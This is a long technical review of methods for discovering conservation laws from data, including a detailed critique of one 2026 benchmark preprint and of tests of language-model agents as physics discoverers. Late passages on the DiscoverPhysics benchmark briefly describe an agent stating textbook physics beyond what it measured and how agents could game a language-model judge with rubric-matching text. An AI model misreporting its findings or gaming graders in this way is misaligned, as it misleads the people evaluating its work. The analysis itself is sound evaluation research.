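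Another kind of trivial law appeared in the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which models waves in shallow water. A conserved quantity in this equation is the integral of an expression over the length of the water. If the expression is the slope of another function, the integral equals the difference between that function's values at the two ends. This difference is always zero because the model sets the wave height to zero at both ends.

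Liu and colleagues noticed that every trivial expression of this kind contains a term that changes sign with one of the derivatives, so they supplied only the absolute values of the derivatives. In a related equation for light in optical fibres, the same precaution prevented the discovery of a genuine law, conservation of momentum, because absolute values lack the phase information required to express it.

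### Sparse regression without the constant term

Sparse regression builds candidates as weighted sums of terms from a fixed library. It measures how fast each term changes and looks for weights that make the changes cancel. For the oscillator, a small library and its rates of change are:

| Term | x | v | x² | xv | v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | v | −x | 2xv | v² − x² | −2xv |

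The rates of change of x² and v² cancel, so weighting the two terms equally gives the law. The program fixes the norm of the weight vector, which prevents it from setting all the weights to zero.

Libraries of this kind normally include the constant 1. Its rate of change is zero, so a candidate that puts all the weight on it is a perfect solution. Oellerich and Emelianenko (2024), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Automated Recovery of Symbolic Conservation Laws from Limited Data*, omit this term. Other terms can still form identities. If a library contained both sin²(x) and cos²(x), for example, their rates of change would cancel on any data.

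Near-identities are harder to avoid. The largest library in Oellerich and Emelianenko's tests contains x, x³ and sin(x), and for small x the sine is close to x − x³/6. One of their test systems, a reaction network with three substances, has a single law, but many of the libraries produced more than three apparent laws even on 20 noise-free data points. Their program discards any library that yields more laws than there are variables, then chooses the remaining library with the clearest gap between combinations that cancel and combinations that don't. With this rule, it found the correct law in all 1,000 randomly generated datasets at each noise level.

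Another test system has two substances and no conservation law. The program found none in noise-free data, but it reported one or two in each of the four noisy examples. These false laws had weight on most terms in the library, and Oellerich and Emelianenko advise users to check the output for this pattern. Because the data came from one starting point over a short time, a false law only had to stay nearly constant along one short curve, which is easy with many adjustable weights.

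### Finding a second law

Requiring contrast does not exclude redundant results, such as the square of a law already found or a combination of several laws. *Discovering conservation laws from data for control* (2018) notes that in sparse regression any weighted sum of solutions is another solution. Repeating the search may therefore return the same law in a new form.

Mebratie and colleagues prevent this by removing the contrast that the first law depends on. They generate new trajectories from starting points at which that law has the same value. The law and all functions of it are then constant across the whole dataset, like the number 5, and only an independent law can still vary. In a model of three interacting populations, the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the product x₁x₂x₃ are both conserved. With the sum held fixed, the method needed between 50 and 100 data points to find the product. They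 repeat the process, holding all known laws fixed, until a candidate fails a final check that it stays constant.

That check is weaker than the idea behind it because it divides the variation within each trajectory by the candidate's mean there. Adding a large constant to a bad formula, as in 1000 + x, makes this ratio small. The search itself sets the value on the first trajectory to 1, which excludes a function that is zero everywhere but still allows the constant 1. Mebratie and colleagues recommend choosing a range of starting points so that the values on the other trajectories do not cluster around 1.

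They credit the idea of fixing a known law to Wetzel and colleagues, whose network learned the energy of the orbits once all of them had the same angular momentum. Wetzel and colleagues also used this idea to look for a second invariant in special relativity, where theory says there is only one. Two observers moving relative to each other assign different times and positions to the same event, but both calculate the same *spacetime interval*, −t² + x² + y² + z². The network learned this quantity and matched observations of the same event with about 92% accuracy. When every event had the same interval, the accuracy fell to 57%. This agrees with the theory, but Wetzel and colleagues warn that a network too weak to learn a second invariant would produce the same result.

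Experimenters can rarely choose starting points this precisely. With fixed data, a program can compare gradients instead. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting values often learned closely related functions, so they train several networks together and penalise parallel gradients. Adriazola and colleagues train one network at a time and divide its angle-based loss by the squared length of the part of its gradient that is perpendicular to all the earlier networks' gradients.

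Once x² + v² has been found for the oscillator, this loss gives every function the same score. Let θ be the angle between the new gradient and the law's gradient. The law's gradient is perpendicular to the motion, so the squared cosine of the angle between the new gradient and the motion is sin²θ. The squared length of the new gradient's independent part is also sin²θ, so the loss is always 1. Hillar and Sommer's result for the published formula is also a flat score, but here a flat score is correct because the oscillator has no second law. In larger systems, Adriazola and colleagues estimate the number of laws from where the loss first rises sharply.

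A test of independence can also correct a researcher's count of conservation laws. For a weight attached to two springs at right angles, with one frequency twice the other, AI Poincaré 2.0's first author expected two laws. Angular momentum is not conserved in this system, but the program still found three laws. The researchers eventually recognised the third as a little-known invariant that other physicists had already described.

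### Counting laws without a formula

Some methods count a system's laws without proposing candidate formulas, so they cannot return a trivial one. They rely on the fact that each independent law confines a trajectory to a smaller part of the state space. AI Poincaré 1.0, the predecessor of Liu and colleagues' program, estimates the dimension of the surface that a trajectory fills and subtracts it from the number of state variables to get the number of laws. The oscillator has two state variables and its trajectory is a one-dimensional circle, so it has one law.

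Liu and colleagues note that the older program assumes a trajectory eventually explores the whole surface available to it. A short recording of a moving system is a curve, whatever the system conserves. Subtracting the curve's one dimension from the d state variables gives d − 1 laws, the number of local invariants that the flow-box theorem guarantees.

*Discovering conservation laws using optimal transport and manifold learning* (Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić, 2023) compares whole trajectories by shape. It treats each trajectory as a cloud of points and calculates how far, at minimum, the points of one cloud would have to move to form another. For oscillator trajectories with radii 1 and 2, every point moves outwards by 1, so the distance is 1. The program then places similar trajectories close together and counts the dimensions this arrangement needs. The oscillator's trajectories form a line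 ordered by energy. A planet's orbits need three dimensions, which correspond to the energy, the angular momentum and the orientation of the orbit.

The method works without measurement times and tolerates a lot of noise, but it needs recordings long enough to show a trajectory's full shape. Two short arcs from the same circle would look like different trajectories, even though they have the same energy.

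Approximate laws also affect the count. Lu and colleagues found one law for the double pendulum over the full range of energies, but two when they used only low-energy trajectories. At low energy, the pendulum behaves like two separate oscillators, each nearly conserving its own energy. AI Poincaré 2.0 counted five laws instead of four for three bodies with masses in the ratio 400 : 20 : 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the momentum of the heaviest body hardly changes and that the middle one orbits it almost like a lone planet. They regard the ability to detect approximate laws as an advantage, but it makes the count depend on the range and precision of the data.

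### Laws whose value never varies

A search can miss a law if the experimenter accidentally fixes its value across all recordings, although fixing it deliberately helps the search find the next law. Suppose every recording of the oscillator starts with the weight released at x = 1. Then x² + v² always equals 1, and on perfect data its variance ratio is 0/0, the same as for the constant 5. With measurement errors of 0.01 and 100 rows per recording, the means differ only by chance and the ratio is around 100. Further recordings from the same release point do not help. A Siamese network would have nothing to tell apart, and Lu and colleagues' method would find no differences in shape.

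By convention, physicists often describe several moving bodies in a frame where their common centre of mass is at rest. The total momentum is then zero in every run, so the comparison cannot reveal that it is conserved. To discover a conserved quantity by comparing runs, someone has to vary its value between them before knowing that it is conserved.

AI Poincaré 2.0 avoids the problem because it can use the equations of motion to test any state. ConservNet and the shuffling in IRAS can also detect x² + v² in swings released only from x = 1, because they create their own contrast. But on such data they cannot distinguish the energy of a pendulum from the identity c² + s² = 1. Both have the same value in every row, and both vary when noise or shuffling separates the columns. A second recording with a different energy would show which one describes the motion.

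## How a benchmark counts a discovery

A variance ratio ranks candidates, but a program that reports laws also needs a rule for accepting them. *From Data to Laws*, a preprint Rahul Ray posted in March 2026, sets out such a rule. The preprint reports that the program found a law in all four test systems that Ray labels as having one and accepted none in the other five. This result depends on the labels and on which candidates the rule accepts, and a reader can check both against known physics.

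### Two filters and nine systems

Ray's program trains a small neural network ten times on a variance ratio and keeps the version whose output varies least relative to its mean. It then looks for formulas in several ways. For systems with polynomial laws, it calculates which weighted sum of terms varies least along the recordings. For every system, it also runs PySR to find formulas that reproduce the network's output. A formula counts as a discovery if it passes two filters on test runs not used in the search.

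To pass the *constancy gate*, a formula must have a relative standard deviation below 0.01, averaged across runs. The program calculates this for each run by dividing the standard deviation of the formula's values by the absolute value of their mean.

The *diversity filter* compares runs with one another:

ρ = (standard deviation of the run means) / (average standard deviation within a run)

Candidates with ρ below 10 fail. This is the variance ratio turned upside down, with standard deviations in place of variances.

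Ray tested the diversity filter by removing it and changing nothing else in the program. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of the atmosphere, the program with the filter rejected formulas with relative standard deviations as low as 0.00046 because their ρ was only about 0.16. Without the filter, it accepted a formula with a relative standard deviation of 0.00028 whose value hardly differed between runs. Any threshold from 5 to 50 kept such formulas out. This is good evidence that a constancy score needs a contrast criterion as well, although Ray ran each variant only once and no other system in the comparison showed the effect.

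Ray reports F1, a summary score that combines the share of accepted formulas that are true with the share of true laws found. On the Lorenz system, this score does not distinguish a correct null result from a false discovery. It is 0.00 both with the filter, when the program correctly finds nothing, and without it, when the program reports a false law.

### Laws in the systems labelled lawless

The table compares Ray's labels with the quantities that the equations conserve.

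| System | Ray's label | Conserved quantity | Formula accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | law | energy, which depends on stiffness and mass | trigonometric |
| Predators and prey (Lotka–Volterra) | law | logarithmic formula with four constants | found by PySR |
| Two weights, three springs | law | energy, which depends on three stiffnesses | logarithm of the summed momenta |
| Hénon–Heiles | law | energy | energy |
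| Double pendulum | none | energy | none |
| Restricted three-body problem | none | Jacobi constant | none |
| Burgers equation | none | spatial mean, zero in every run | none |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | none, apart from a "trivial" mean | spatial mean, zero in every run | none |
| Lorenz | none | none known at these settings | none |

The double pendulum is the clearest error. Ray derives its equations from the standard Hamiltonian, which is conserved because it does not depend on time. Lu and colleagues simulated a double pendulum with the same masses and arm lengths and recovered from its trajectories a quantity whose rank correlation with the energy was 0.996. The double pendulum can move chaotically and still conserve energy. The motion of three bodies under gravity is also chaotic, and *AI Poincaré* (2020) cites Poincaré's proof that in three dimensions such a system has exactly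 ten conserved quantities.

In the restricted three-body problem, a small body moves under the gravity of two large ones that circle each other. Its conserved quantity is the Jacobi constant, which *Deep Learning Based Dynamics Identification and Linearization of Orbital Problems* (2024) gives as

C = Ω²r² + 2μ₁/r₁ + 2μ₂/r₂ − v²

Here Ω is the angular speed at which the two large bodies orbit each other, r is the small body's distance from their centre of mass, and v is its speed in a frame that rotates with them. The large bodies have mass fractions μ₁ and μ₂ and lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from the small body.

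Ray's program accepted nothing on either system, so it got a perfect score for avoiding false positives. If it had found the exact energy of the double pendulum, the benchmark would have counted that correct result as a false discovery because of the label, which means that a program better at finding invariants would score worse on these two systems.

The program may have come close to finding the Jacobi constant, the conserved quantity in the three-body problem. Its best formula had a relative standard deviation of 0.0012, well inside the constancy gate, but failed the diversity filter. Ray starts the runs near the Lagrange points, where the small body can remain at rest relative to the large ones. The Jacobi constant changes very little around each of these points, so slow runs that start near the same one have almost equal values. A fairly accurate approximation to the constant could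 therefore fail the filter because its values differ too little between runs. The preprint does not give the rejected formula, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened.

Ray's scores conflict with the labels. A system without laws has no true discoveries to make, so no method should have an F1 above zero on it. Yet a Hamiltonian neural network, which learns an energy function from data, scores 0.33 on the double pendulum and 0.89 on the three-body problem. A score of 0.33 results if one in five accepted formulas counts as true and no law is missed, and that proportion matches the false discovery rate of 0.8 that Ray reports. The scoring evidently counted a formula as a true law of a system labelled lawless.

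The label for the Lorenz system looks correct. *A geometrical method towards first integrals for dynamical systems* derives two invariants for the system, both of which involve time as well as the state. They hold only when the constant b in the Lorenz equations equals 1 or 2σ, where σ is another constant. Ray sets b to 8/3 and σ to 10, so neither invariant applies.

### Division by the mean

The constancy gate divides by the mean, so any formula with bounded values can pass if it has a large enough offset, as 1000 + x does. This flaw doesn't depend on the labels. In practice, the diversity filter has to do all the screening.

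The same division can make a true law fail the test. In the usual formula, a double pendulum released at rest with both arms horizontal has an energy of 0. Suppose another run has an energy of 0.001 and measurement errors make the calculated value fluctuate by 0.001. The ratio for that run is 1. Ray uses 75 test runs for a system of this kind, so this one run raises the average ratio to 0.013 and the energy fails, even if the ratio for the other 74 runs is 0. Adding 10 to the energy formula would have no physical effect, but the energy would then pass.

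Ray's two fluid equations show the problem at its most extreme. In the Burgers equation, a simplified one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid, the velocity u changes at the rate

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x (ν ∂u/∂x − ½u²)

where ν is the viscosity. The average of the right-hand side over the domain depends only on the difference between the bracket's values at the two ends. On a periodic domain these values are equal, so the mean velocity never changes. Ray states that this equation has no exact invariant. McQuighan and Wayne (2016), in *An explanation of metastability in the viscous Burgers equation*, study a family of its periodic solutions whose integral over the domain is 2πc at every time, where c is a constant.

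The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, also conserves the mean. Roy and Driscoll (2026), in *Amortized Generative Modeling of Invariant Measures across A Family of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDEs*, set the mean to zero and left it out of the state. Ray instead added it to the list of candidates by hand, so that the program would accept it if it passed. The mean failed for both equations, with a relative standard deviation of 0.406 for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and 0.094 for Burgers.

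Ray builds all the starting states from sine or cosine waves, which average to zero, so the mean stays zero throughout every run. Each of the two figures is therefore probably one rounding error divided by another. The diversity filter would have rejected the mean anyway, since it is the same in all runs. An answer of "no law" is defensible for these recordings, but the program reached it partly by a meaningless division.

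### Two energy curves that cross

In three of the four systems with laws, the physical constants differ from run to run. Ray includes this variation as a test of generalisation and notes that a formula with fixed coefficients can be conserved in every run only if it contains those constants or does not depend on them. The argument below uses only Ray's equations and parameter ranges, and does not appear in the preprint or in a published reply to it. It shows that for the weight on a spring, a formula that does not depend on the physical constants can be conserved in every run only if it is itself a constant.

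With position q, momentum p, stiffness k and mass m, the energy is p²/(2m) + ½kq². Ray draws k and m separately for each run, between 0.5 and 1.5. Take two possible runs:

Run A, with k = m = 1:  q² + p² = 1

Run B, with k = m = 0.5:  ¼q² + p² = 0.52

Run A traces a circle and run B an ellipse, and both pass through the state q = 0.8, p = 0.6. The energy there is 0.5 in run A and 0.52 in run B, so calculating it requires k and m as well as q and p. A formula F(q, p) that depends only on the state has a single value at that point, so if it is constant along each curve, it must have the same value on both.

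This reasoning extends to the whole plane. Suppose F is continuous and constant on every energy curve the system can produce. For k = m = 0.5, the curve through q = 1, p = 0 reaches the p axis at p = 0.5. For k = m = 1.5, the curve through that second state reaches the q axis at q = 1/3. F therefore has the same value at q = 1 and q = 1/3, and repeating the two steps extends this to 1/9, 1/27 and so on. These states approach the rest point, so by continuity F(1, 0) equals the value of F at rest. The same steps work from any other starting position on the q axis, and every energy curve crosses that axis, so F has the same value everywhere.

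The program has no access to the constants, and the argument would fail if it did. The network receives only the state, the libraries of terms contain only state variables, and PySR receives states paired with the network's output. Ray suggests adding the parameters to the library as future work.

A continuous formula could also fit a finite dataset without being a law of the system. It could take different values on recorded curves that do not touch, such as a very large ellipse and the smaller ones it encloses. The formula would then fail on other runs that cross the gap between those curves.

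The same obstacle applies to smooth formulas for the two coupled weights. At a given state, the stiffnesses affect only how fast the two momenta change, so a formula conserved for every choice of stiffness cannot depend on the momenta. It cannot depend on the positions either, because suitable momenta can move them in any direction.

Ray's predator-prey results are similar. The true law combines x, y, ln x and ln y with weights that vary between runs. Its relative standard deviation is about 0.0000006 when calculated with each run's own constants. The program's best combination of the same four terms with fixed weights reached only 0.231. Ray's appendix argues that this method recovers the exact law from perfect data, but that is true only if the constants are the same in all runs.

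Only Hénon–Heiles escapes the problem, because it has no varying constants. The program recovered its energy exactly, which is a real discovery.

### What the accepted formulas can be

Ray describes the formula accepted for the weight on a spring as a trigonometric combination with a relative standard deviation of 0.0001, and treats it as a conserved quantity in an unfamiliar form. Since the formula contains only q and p, either it always equals the same constant or it is not conserved in every possible run. A constant has ρ = 0 and should fail the diversity filter. A formula that varies can pass even if it differs little between runs. With a relative standard deviation of 0.0001, it can reach ρ = 10 if its run means differ by about 0.1%.

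The more natural candidate, q² + p², would do worse. It is proportional to the energy when k = m = 1, but in a run with k = 1.5 and m = 1 its relative standard deviation is 0.14, fourteen times the limit. It can pass the constancy gate only with an added offset.

A formula that is not conserved can also pass both filters. Suppose that 74 of the 75 test runs swing between −1 and 1, and the remaining one between −20 and 20. The candidate 1000 + x² changes throughout every swing, but its average relative standard deviation is only 0.002, and its ρ is 10.2. The large swing greatly increases the spread of the run means, while its variation within the run is averaged over all 75 runs. If the denominator were the square root of the average variance within a run, ρ would be 1.4 and the candidate would fail. The example is contrived, but a few extreme runs can help any formula that grows steeply with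 amplitude to pass.

The training loss can also produce near-constant outputs. Ray adds 0.0001 only to the denominator of the variance ratio, so a network that always returns zero gets the lowest possible loss, even though Ray describes the ratio as preventing constant solutions. The choice among the ten trained networks then favours outputs with a large mean. If the chosen output is nearly constant, PySR will fit a nearly constant formula to it.

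The formula accepted for the two coupled weights is more clearly wrong. Ray describes it as a logarithmic function of the sum of the momenta, with a relative standard deviation of 0.00001. But the outer springs pull on the weights, so this sum changes at the rate −k₁q₁ − k₃q₂, where k₁ and k₃ are the stiffnesses of those springs. A function of the sum can stay almost constant only if it barely depends on the sum. For example, log(1000 + p₁ + p₂) has a relative standard deviation of 0.0001 when the sum swings between −1 and 1. Its mean is almost the same for larger swings, so its ρ is below 0.001 and the diversity filter should reject it.

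The preprint does not report ρ for any accepted formula, so a reader cannot tell whether extreme runs put the formulas over the threshold or whether the program applied the filter differently from the description. Someone could calculate the values from the code and datasets, which Ray says are public.

The noise experiment adds to the doubt. Ray added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the recordings and reports that the program still succeeded on all four systems, with relative standard deviations below 0.001. Errors of that size should make the value of a true law vary much more. For a weight with k = m = 1 released at q = 1, they give the energy a relative standard deviation of about 0.2, and the weight would have to swing 200 times as far to reduce it to 0.001. In the Hénon–Heiles system at an energy of 1/8, the exact energy law would have a relative standard deviation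 of roughly 0.4 and would fail the constancy gate. Unless Ray left the test runs free of noise, which the description does not suggest, the accepted formulas hardly depend on the state.

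## Does predicting new data certify a law

Ray's program checked its formulas on runs the search had not used, and still accepted formulas that cannot be laws of their systems. People often call a formula that passes such a check predictive, but the word covers three different demands. *Held-out accuracy* means the formula fits new data collected in the same way as the old. *Accuracy under new conditions* means it still fits after the experimenter changes the set-up, for example by releasing the weight from further out. *Derivation* means the formula implies a relation the search was not scored on, such as a force law derived from a formula in positions and velocities. The derivative-pair criterion also tests a prediction, but only of slopes the search uses to rank its candidates.

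### What trivial formulas predict

A conserved quantity should keep the same value over time, and a constancy test checks only that. It also relates the variables to each other, so one can be predicted from another. If x² + v² equals 1 for the weight on the spring, then at x = 0.6 the weight must have a speed of 0.8. The identity sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1 places no limit on the speed.

The law also yields a relation that was not in the table of positions and velocities. Since x² + v² is constant, its rate of change is zero:

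2xv + 2v(dv/dt) = 0

Dividing by 2v gives dv/dt = −x, which is the equation of motion. The table applies the same tests to other candidates.

| Candidate | Constant on held-out data | Constant under new conditions | What its derivative implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin²(x) + cos²(x) | yes | yes | 0 = 0 |
| 1/(1000 + x²), from swings up to x = 1 | almost | no, on swings up to x = 100 | the weight does not move |
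| Angular momentum, from fast recordings of the double pendulum | almost | no, in slow swings | gravity exerts no torque |
| c² + s², where c = cos θ and s = sin θ | yes | yes | nothing about how fast θ changes |
| x² + v² | yes | yes | dv/dt = −x |
| (x² + v²)³ | yes | yes | dv/dt = −x |

Testing under new conditions reveals formulas that hold only in a narrow range, including local invariants if the new data leave the region where they hold. It does not rule out sin²(x) + cos²(x) or c² + s². The second is harder to dismiss because it predicts a measured column. Given c, it correctly gives the size of s for any pendulum in any experiment. But the pendulum's speed and acceleration cannot be derived from c² + s². None of the three demands removes a redundant result such as the cube of the energy.

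### Accurate forecasts from wrong equations

An equation can pass a test on held-out data without containing any correct terms. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) simulated Lorenz-84, a three-variable model of the atmosphere. They changed only the strength of the forcing to make the system settle to a fixed point, repeat a cycle or move chaotically. They then removed every true term from a sparse regression program's library of candidate terms. In two of five trajectories that followed a small repeating cycle, the resulting equations still fit held-out data perfectly (R² = 1.00).

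More data from the same motion may not help. Gallo and colleagues calculate the average squared difference between two equations over the states that the system visits. If this difference is zero, no amount of data from that motion can distinguish the equations. If it is small, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to it. At the fixed point, sparse regression failed even when its library contained only the true terms. On a larger cycle, it recovered the equations almost perfectly, so recovery did not require chaotic motion.

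*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example that a reader can check by hand. A body circles a fixed centre at radius 1 and speed 1. An inverse-square pull of 1/r² and a spring-like pull of r both produce exactly this motion. Releasing the body from rest at radius 2 distinguishes the two laws, because the initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square pull and 2 under the spring-like pull. After 0.4 time units, the two predicted radii differ by 0.138.

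The example also applies to invariants. On the circular orbit, the spring energy ½v² + ½r² stays constant whichever force acts. But when the body is released from radius 2 under an inverse-square pull, the spring energy falls from 2 to 1 by the time the body reaches radius 1.

When readings are noisy, repeating an experiment helps a learner choose between two laws only if the experiment can distinguish them. If each reading of the radius has a random error of 0.1, a learner using a single release chooses the wrong law about 25% of the time. Averaging 12 releases reduces this to below 1%, but with readings from the circular orbit it stays at 50% however many are taken. Yuan and Liu prove that, for a broad class of systems, a learner can recover the law to any accuracy if and only if the permitted experiments can distinguish every pair of candidates.

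A test outside the training range may not include the conditions that would expose a wrong equation. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, recommends such tests but warns that the test data may not distinguish between candidate equations. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives an example from a program in which language-model agents search for equations. The program's equations met the accuracy threshold outside the training range on all twelve test problems, but one equation lacked the correct dependence on temperature. The missing factor varied by only 1.2% along the recorded path. On five other problems, the program found the exact equation but selected a version with negligible extra terms.

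### Simulators that do not conserve energy

*Prediction Is Not Physics*, a course project at Yale, examines whether a simulator that predicts motion accurately also conserves energy. The students trained a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise, on three simulated systems. The model predicts how the state changes over 0.005 time units, and repeating this step produces a trajectory. The table gives the standard deviation of energy within a trajectory for the training simulations and the model's output.

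| System | Mean squared prediction error | Energy variation in the simulation | Energy variation in the model's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Weight on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios make the failure look worse than it is. Energy in the simulations varies only through tiny numerical errors, so almost any imperfect model would have a huge ratio. The pendulums' energies could range from −9.8 to 4.5, so a variation of 0.023 is about 0.2% of that range. The prediction error would also lead one to expect a variation of roughly this size. If that error is in physical units, it is typically 0.018, which would change the energy by 0.037 if it occurred in an angular velocity of 2. However, each recording covers only about half a swing, and the errors could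 build up over a longer run.

The students tried to prevent the drift with learned invariants. They gave the model one invariant as an input and, after each step, adjusted the state to bring a second invariant back towards its initial value. Energy still varied, so a learned invariant does not guarantee that energy is conserved. They reported no run without the correction, so it is unclear whether the correction helped.

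When the students also gave the network the true energy at the start of each trajectory as a partial target, its output matched the energy with an R² of at least 0.996. Without this target, R² fell below 0.001 for the pendulum and the spring, possibly because the constancy score compares only neighbouring steps, between which very little changes. For the weight on the spring, the average squared change in position per step is only about 0.025% of the position's variance, so even position looks nearly conserved.

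### Orbits without a force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits can also produce the force law behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and used PySR to fit a formula to its force predictions.

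Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. With a comparison model that received the true state, PySR returned Newton's law for every sample.

Missing information may explain part of the failure. The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The comparison model received the masses, whereas the transformer received only positions, rounded to bins about 1.4% of the Earth-Sun distance in width. The transformer could have inferred the planet's acceleration but probably not the force. The missing information does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance.

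In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace another part of the failure to the bins. The transformer started with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins and never fully learned which ones were close together. The researchers switched to continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use. With two positions, they could read the force from the network's internal values almost exactly (R² = 0.999). With 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998.

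The network with 100 positions predicted future motion more accurately than the one that had learned the force, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. The ellipse's size and orientation are conserved quantities of the orbit, and its long axis depends only on the planet's energy per unit mass and the mass of the star. The more accurate network had therefore learned invariants rather than a meaningless shortcut. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a scientific model. They expect only the force-based network to work in radically new situations, but did not test this.

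### Simplicity and explanation as further tests

Two formulas that make the same predictions under every possible intervention describe the same behaviour, and no experiment could distinguish them. This is the argument for relying on prediction alone, and it is why Yuan and Liu do not require a program to find one particular expression. But experimenters can try only some interventions, and many formulas may agree on all of those.

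Preferring simplicity helps to choose among candidates, but it would also favour the constant 5 and, on fast recordings of the double pendulum, the false momentum law. Some researchers therefore ask for an explanation as well.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction and explanation separately. It tests agents based on 11 language models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics. In each of up to 16 rounds, an agent can place particles and choose when to measure them. After the last round, it submits a law as code and a short explanation in words. To pass, the code must predict the motion of held-out particles with a squared error below 10% of the variance in that motion. The explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another language model grades it against a rubric written by an expert.

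GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, at 0.002 of the variance, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus had a slightly higher average explanation score (0.61 against 0.59) and passed half of the worlds within five attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

The choice of experiments mattered too. In one world, the force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. Opus measured the particles for longer in one run, noticed the change and found the law. In another run, it measured only over short times and submitted a law with a steady force.

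A correct formula can lose marks for its explanation. In one world, the force follows a fractional version of the equation for gravity in two dimensions, and an agent running Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law. The mean squared error on held-out particles was only 0.0005, but the judge gave the explanation 0.5 because it did not describe the fractional equation. If the exponent in that equation is α, the force falls with distance as r^(2α−3), which is exactly an inverse-square law when α is ½. The tiny error makes it plausible that the agent had the right formula and lost marks for describing it in ordinary terms.

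An agent can also score well by reciting known physics. In the plain gravity world, Opus stated that the constant in the force law was 1/(2π), or about 0.159, and received full marks, although its own fit to the data gave 0.191. The textbook value was apparently right, but the explanation went beyond what the agent had measured. Since the judge compares only the text with the rubric, an agent could pair a flexible formula that fits the data with a description of the physics it expects the rubric to contain. Requiring both scores makes this harder but doesn't check that the text describes the code.

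The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, might also favour models from its own family. Wiemann and colleagues note that it rated GPT-5.5 above Opus 4.7 when the agents had two, four or eight rounds. They find this reassuring but recommend using several judges.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, define a correct explanation by its predictions. They let 12 language models explore simulated rooms with balls and boxes, without a research task. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, and one more scene followed ordinary physics. A report counts as correct if its observable predictions match those of the true law across the allowed interventions, whatever mechanism it proposes. Another language model judges this and separately checks whether the recorded experiments support the report.

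One scene shows why interventions matter. A red ball and a blue ball collided twice. Both changed colour in the first collision and changed back in the second. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6-Astra then made two red balls collide. They stayed red, as exchange predicts, whereas flipping would have turned both blue.

GPT-6-Astra's reports passed the evidence check in 97.6% of runs but were correct in 19.0%. They met both criteria in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and no other model met both in any run. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but never with adequate evidence.

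Reports can pass the evidence check by describing ordinary behaviour or only part of a law. For example, one report established that red balls attract each other but not how the force depends on distance. GPT-5.6-Luna passed this check in 38.1% of runs without identifying a single altered law. Like an identity, a well-supported report of ordinary behaviour is true but contains no information about the law in question. The correctness check excludes such reports, but the judge must know the true law to apply it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how to evaluate findings when nobody knows the answer yet.

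### Proofs of conservation

If the equations of motion are known, a program can prove that a formula is conserved by using the chain rule to derive its rate of change symbolically and checking that the result is zero everywhere, as it is for x² + v² on the oscillator. The proof covers every trajectory, including unrecorded ones.

The same procedure proves that sin²(x) + cos²(x) is conserved. Its derivative with respect to x is 2 sin(x)cos(x) − 2 cos(x)sin(x), which is zero before the program uses any equation of motion. The proof is valid because an identity keeps its value along every trajectory. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) therefore excludes the constant term from its search, as Oellerich and Emelianenko do. Otherwise the program could never report that a system had no invariant.

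One can detect such cases by checking which equations the proof needs. Replacing dx/dt and dv/dt with arbitrary symbols a and b turns the time derivative of x² + v² into 2xa + 2vb, which is not zero in general, while the derivative of the identity remains zero.

A relation such as c² + s² = 1 needs a more selective check. For a pendulum with angular velocity ω, the equations dc/dt = −sω and ds/dt = cω follow from the definitions of c and s as the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle. One can replace only the equation for dω/dt, which contains the effect of gravity. Then c² + s² is still conserved, but the energy is not. This check requires someone to decide which equations are definitions and which describe the physics.

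Programs that derive laws from theory have the same problem. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for a polynomial equation q = 0 that fits the data and follows from a list of axioms. If the axioms are equations h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and so on, the program proves its result by writing q as a sum of h₁, h₂ and so on, each multiplied by a polynomial. Anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the terms, but the result is only as reliable as the axioms.

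Setting every multiplier to zero gives the trivial result 0 = 0. To exclude it, Cory-Wright and colleagues require the coefficients of all terms containing the quantity of interest to add up to 1. This still allows some trivial results. For example, if the quantity of interest is p and one axiom says that two measured distances satisfy d₁ = 2d₂, then 2pd₂ − pd₁ = 0 follows from the axiom and its coefficients add up to 1, but the equation holds for every value of p.

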